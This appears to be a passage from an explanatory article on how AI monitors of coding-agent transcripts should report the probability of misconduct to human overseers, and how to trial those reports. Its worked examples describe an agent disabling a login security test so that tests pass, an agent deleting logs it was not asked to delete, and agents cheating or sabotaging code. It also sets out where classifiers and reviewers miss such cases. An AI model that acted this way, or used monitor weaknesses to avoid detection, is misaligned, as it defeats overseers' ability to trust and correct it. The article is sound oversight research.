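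A probability can also change how much effort people put into checking. Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. Across all statements, showing the AI's probability made people roughly a tenth less likely to use outside sources. People's own judgment became slightly less accurate, mostly on statements that the AI rated below 25%, where accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. The radiologists took only 4% longer with the AI than without it.

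Dell'Acqua (2022), whom the fact-checking researchers cite, found a larger drop in effort. More precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, and people were more accurate overall with a less precise AI.

Spending less effort on an obvious case can be reasonable because it leaves more time for harder ones. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that for a question with only two possible answers, advice never makes a rational person's decisions worse on average, even if it leads them to investigate less. With three or more possible answers, advice can make decisions worse on average, because it may settle one question well enough that the person stops investigating before they reach another that matters.

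A transcript usually has more than two possible explanations. The agent may be innocent, may have cheated on a test, or may have sabotaged the code. An overseer who reads "0.5% probability of sabotage" might reasonably close the transcript and never discover that the agent cheated.

Real overseers can also skim transcripts they should read carefully. If a low probability leads them to read weak-band transcripts so quickly that they miss half the misconduct, those reviews have no net benefit.

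## Writing the report and testing it on overseers

The best report for an overseer depends on how much time they have and what they already know. A company that monitors coding agents has at least three kinds of reader for these reports. A front-line reviewer works through a queue and knows nothing about a transcript before opening it. An investigator has other information, such as network logs or earlier cases. An automated second stage is a program or model that selects which transcripts reach a person.

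| Reader | What comes first | What is available on request | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line reviewer | The posterior, written as a count, with a suggested action | Base rate and likelihood ratio | The reviewer has no better base rate and no time for arithmetic |
| Investigator | The posterior and the likelihood ratio, with a control for changing the base rate | Test results and each monitor's score | The investigator may know a better base rate or have evidence to add |
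| Automated second stage | The log likelihood ratio of every transcript, flagged or not | Raw score, monitor version and a list of what the monitor read | A program can do the arithmetic and keep running totals |

Some automated second stages work with much less information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that checks risky actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before the agent takes them. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. In tests on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, the filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the cases, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 11. Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate to 0.4% and raised the ratio to about 208, but the share of missed cases rose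 to 17%.

A yes-or-no flag is enough here because the second stage reads the same material itself, but a program that adds up evidence over weeks would need more. If the second stage is a language model, it should judge the transcript without seeing the first monitor's probability, so that a program can combine the two scores with fitted weights.

### A report for the strong band

Suppose a user asks an agent to get some login tests passing, and the monitor puts the transcript in the strong band. The full report could read:

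> **Of 140 transcripts that score like this, about 40 contain misconduct (29%).** The agent is probably innocent, but the transcript is well worth reading.
>
> **Base rate:** 1 in 10,000, from the team's reviews of routine coding by this model between September and November. The true rate could be from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which would make the chance of misconduct 4% to 80%.
>
> **Strength of evidence:** Scores like this are about 4,000 times more common in transcripts with misconduct than in innocent ones. The team measured this on 300,000 innocent transcripts and 100 staged cases.
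>
> **What triggered the score:** At step 212, the agent changed a shared setting so that the login security test no longer runs. The user had asked it to "get the login tests passing". (Link to step 212)
>
> **Severity if confirmed:** 5 out of 10. Other teams rely on this test, but the change is easy to undo.
>
> **What to do:** The next step is to read the transcript before deciding whether to halt the agent. The 29% already accounts for the base rate and step 212, so adjusting it for either would count them twice.

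The count comes first because it answers the reviewer's question and people handle natural frequencies better than percentages. The likelihood ratio comes later because a reader who saw "4,000 times" first might take it for the odds of guilt. The last line helps the reader avoid counting the base rate or step 212 twice.

Choosing the right passage to quote is difficult. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight language models could find decisions that a user ought to check and point to the evidence for them. One part of the test used 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something. No model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. Most scores improved when a program first grouped related actions and linked each piece of evidence to its place in the original record. A monitor will therefore sometimes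 quote the wrong passage, so the reviewer needs a link to the whole transcript. Software should copy the quotation from the log, with its step number, so that the monitor can't paraphrase it.

The passage should also show what the agent did rather than how the agent described it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that browses the web. One participant had it order food, then read in its log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its auto mode classifier so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

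The report should show the user's request next to the action, so that a reviewer can judge whether, for example, "get the login tests passing" covers disabling one of those tests. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

### Why severity is separate

What the overseer should do about a given probability of misconduct depends on how severe the misconduct would be. If a needless halt costs $5,000 and failing to halt a guilty agent costs $20,000, halting is worthwhile above 20%, as before. If failing to halt would cost $200,000, the threshold falls to 2.4%, or odds of 1 to 40. If it would cost only $2,000, the threshold rises to 71%. A 29% chance of misconduct therefore justifies halting the agent in the first two cases but not in the third. An overseer who received a single "risk score" that mixed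 severity with probability couldn't tell these cases apart.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale that a designer could adapt. A reversible action in the agent's own workspace scores 0, harm such as deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company scores 10. A second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, which would help reviewers recognise benign triggers.

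### A control for the base rate

In the investigator's version, the program stores the likelihood ratio and recalculates the posterior whenever the investigator picks a new base rate. Suppose the investigator learns that the agent was running security tests with internet access, and that 1 in 1,000 transcripts of such work contain misconduct. Choosing that base rate raises the probability from 29% to 80%. Choosing it again changes nothing, because the new base rate replaces the old one. If each click instead multiplied the displayed odds by ten, a second click would raise the probability to 98%.

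An investigator could still count step 212 twice by choosing a higher base rate because of it. The control should therefore offer a list of groups with measured rates. The groups should be defined by facts known before the run, such as the model, the kind of task and the agent's permissions. A free slider would let investigators adjust the base rate until the probability matched their hunch. The group's rate should also leave out the transcript under investigation. If a batch of 200 transcripts has two known cases and this is one of them, the right rate is 1 in 199 rather than 1 in 100.

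Evidence the monitor hasn't read needs its own entry. Suppose network logs show that the agent contacted an unknown server and that, among transcripts in the strong band, 30% of those with misconduct have such a connection, compared with 5% of innocent ones. The connection has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability of misconduct from 29% to 71%. The display should keep the 29% beside the new number, with the investigator's reason for the change, so that the next reader doesn't count the connection again.

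### A report for the weak band

Reviewers are likely to dismiss a weak-band report because it will nearly always turn out to be a false alarm. Its wording has to make clear that this is expected and that the review is still worth its cost:

> **Of 200 transcripts that score like this, about 1 is misconduct (0.5%).** Please read this one. A review is worthwhile above 0.25%, even though most batches of 50 contain no misconduct.
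>
> **Results so far:** The team has read 1,990 transcripts like this since September and found 10 cases.
>
> **What to check:** At step 88, the agent deleted a folder of log files. The user had asked it to free up disk space. Did the user mean to include those logs? (Link to step 88)
>
> **Severity if confirmed:** 6 out of 10. Nobody can recover the logs.
>
> (Show base rate and strength of evidence)

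An individual reviewer may go weeks without finding anything, so the report includes the whole team's results. It avoids the word "weak", which some people take as evidence of innocence, and gives the reviewer a specific question to answer. It shows the base rate and likelihood ratio only when the reviewer asks for them, because someone who reads "50 times more common in misconduct" could overestimate the chance of misconduct.

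The software can also ask the reviewer for a one-line reason, tied to a specific step in the transcript, before they close it. This takes a few seconds and lets the team check the reviewer's reasoning, since security analysts often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports short reports with a number in them but doesn't explain what the number should mean. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, advises companies to keep requests for human approval short and clear instead of showing people long logs, and to include the risk of the action or a confidence score. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) wrote for EU institutions, includes an item on whether a system displays confidence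 scores with its outputs. A monitor could satisfy that item by showing its raw score of 8 out of 10 as "80% confident", which would mislead readers.

The EU's AI Act has a binding rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to interpret the output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't prescribe an alert, a ratio or a probability. A posterior with its base rate and test results would help an overseer interpret the output much more than a bare alert would.

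The rule doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as employment, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. An agent that fixes an AI company's own code probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that screens job applicants may well be.

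### A trial of four displays

A company shouldn't assume that a report works just because it follows the guidance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

A new display can also make overseers faster without making them more accurate. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' transcripts 38% faster with a new interface than with an existing one, but the questions tested whether they could find information, not whether they could spot misconduct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, the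 new display left them more confident than the old one that the agent was right. The display would have looked like a success if the trial had measured only speed and satisfaction.

The company should randomly assign overseers, rather than transcripts, to four displays, so that nobody learns from one display how to read another:

1. A raw alert
2. The likelihood ratio
3. The posterior
4. The posterior with its base rate and likelihood ratio

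All four groups need the same training, including the base rate and the costs of reviews and mistakes. They should see the same quoted passage and severity rating. Otherwise, the fourth group might do better because it had more information about the case, and the trial couldn't show whether the display itself helped. The designer should settle the exact wording beforehand. *The message matters*, a study of computer aids for breast screening, found that changing the message in a yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected rare cancers.

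The trial should measure:

- **Effective likelihood ratios**, with answers in the form "1 in ___", because whole percentages can't express 1 in 10,000.
- **Missed misconduct**, counting transcripts that overseers never opened separately from those they opened and wrongly cleared.
- **Wasted reviews and needless halts.**
- **Time** per transcript and for the whole queue.
- **Total cost**, which in the running example is $50 × reviews + $5,000 × needless halts + $20,000 × missed cases.

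Total cost should decide which report is better, because the other measures can conflict. Suppose reviewers with raw alerts open a random 30% of the 10,089 flagged transcripts, while reviewers with the full report open every transcript in the strong band and 40% of those in the weak band. Both groups recognise 70% of the misconduct they open, and neither halts an agent needlessly. The second group wastes about 1,000 more reviews but catches 42 cases instead of 19, so its total cost is about $1.2 million instead of $1.6 million.

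### How many people

The cheapest version of the trial gives people written reports and asks for a probability and a decision, without having them read any transcripts. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who answer correctly with the two displays. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive result to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 12% to 25%, about the difference between plain text and the nomogram in the British trial with doctors, each group needs about 136 people. Four groups need 544.

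That is enough for one planned comparison. Comparing every pair of displays means six comparisons, and keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% takes about 210 people per group, or 840 in all. Few companies have that many reviewers, so most would have to recruit software engineers from outside and then check the result on their own staff.

### Seeding rare cases

To find out whether overseers catch misconduct when they read a transcript, the company has to plant known cases in the queue, because written reports can't show this. The planted cases have to be about as rare as misconduct is in real work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that only three or four women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer, whereas targets appear in half the trials of a standard laboratory search task.

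*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) shows how to do this in a working clinic. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer didn't become noticeably more common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during normal screening than six of them did when they later reviewed all 100 cases as a single set.

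Anthropic has run a similar test with people who approve an agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. 13.6% of them blocked the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline is another reason to plant some cases late in a shift.

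Each of those sessions produced just one useful observation, which is why trials with rare cases are so expensive. Suppose a company wants to detect whether a new display raises the share of misconduct that reviewers recognise from 70% to 85%. By the same formula, each group has to judge about 118 cases of misconduct. The number of transcripts they must read to encounter that many depends on how common misconduct is:

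| Share of transcripts with misconduct | Reviews per group | Cost per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a typical laboratory task | 236 | $12,000 |
| 29%, as in the strong band | 413 | $21,000 |
| 0.5%, as in the weak band | About 23,500 | $1.2 million |

A team that reads 50 transcripts a week would need nine years to finish the weak-band reviews for one group. The true numbers would be higher, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to be similar, so each one adds less information than an independent decision would.

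The company can save money by running the trial in its normal queue, where it pays for most of the reviews anyway, and by planting most of the cases in the strong band. In the weak band, it can use innocent transcripts to compare how many each group opens and how long people spend on them. This will show whether a display leads reviewers to dismiss the band altogether, but not how much misconduct they miss while reading.

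### Signs of failure in use

Reviewers' behaviour can change after the trial, so the team should keep checking how they respond.

If reviewers respond the same way to both bands, they are probably treating every report as a raw alert. Both bands deserve a review, so reviewers may open them equally often, but they should open strong-band transcripts first and be far more willing to halt those agents before reading the whole transcript. If reviewers halt agents equally often in both bands, the team should ask them what probability they assign to the reports in each band. High answers for both suggest that reviewers are committing the prosecutor's fallacy, while similarly low answers suggest that they have stopped reading the numbers. Separate queues for the two bands may help in either case.

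A confirmed rate that drifts away from the stated one has several possible causes, which call for different remedies. If the strong-band report promises 40 cases in 140 and reviewers confirm far fewer, the number of alerts helps to show why:

| What changed | Strong-band alerts per million transcripts | Confirmed cases | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| Misconduct became half as common | 120 | 20 | 17% |
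| Innocent transcripts score this high twice as often | 240 | 40 | 17% |
| Reviewers miss half the misconduct | 140 | 20 | 14% |

In the second row, the team should update the base rate, but it should first run fresh staged cases through the monitor, because the figures would look the same if the monitor had started to put half as much misconduct in the strong band. In the third row, the team should recalibrate the monitor. In the last row, the stated 29% is still right and the reviewers need help. Planted cases test the reviewers more directly. A count of 140 can vary by about 12 either way by chance, so one month's figures may not be enough to tell which row applies.

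Reviewers who never disagree with the monitor may have stopped judging the transcripts for themselves. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, because few overrides and short response times can be signs of rubber-stamping. Neither sign is conclusive when misconduct is rare. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless. Similarly, a careful reviewer will clear about 199 of every 200 weak-band transcripts. But in the strong band, a reviewer who clears 20 in a row is either missing misconduct or has had a run of harmless transcripts with about a 1 in 840 chance of occurring. One who confirms misconduct in 20 in a row is almost certainly just agreeing with the monitor.

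Agreement between reviewers can be equally uninformative. The EDPS checklist recommends recording how often operators agree, but two reviewers who clear everything in the weak band will agree perfectly. The team learns more by giving a second reviewer a mix of transcripts that the first reviewer cleared and confirmed, without the verdicts. The checklist also recommends periodically testing operators without the system's help, which for transcript reviewers means hiding the monitor's probability on some planted cases. If reviewers catch fewer planted cases when the probability is hidden, they have been relying on it.
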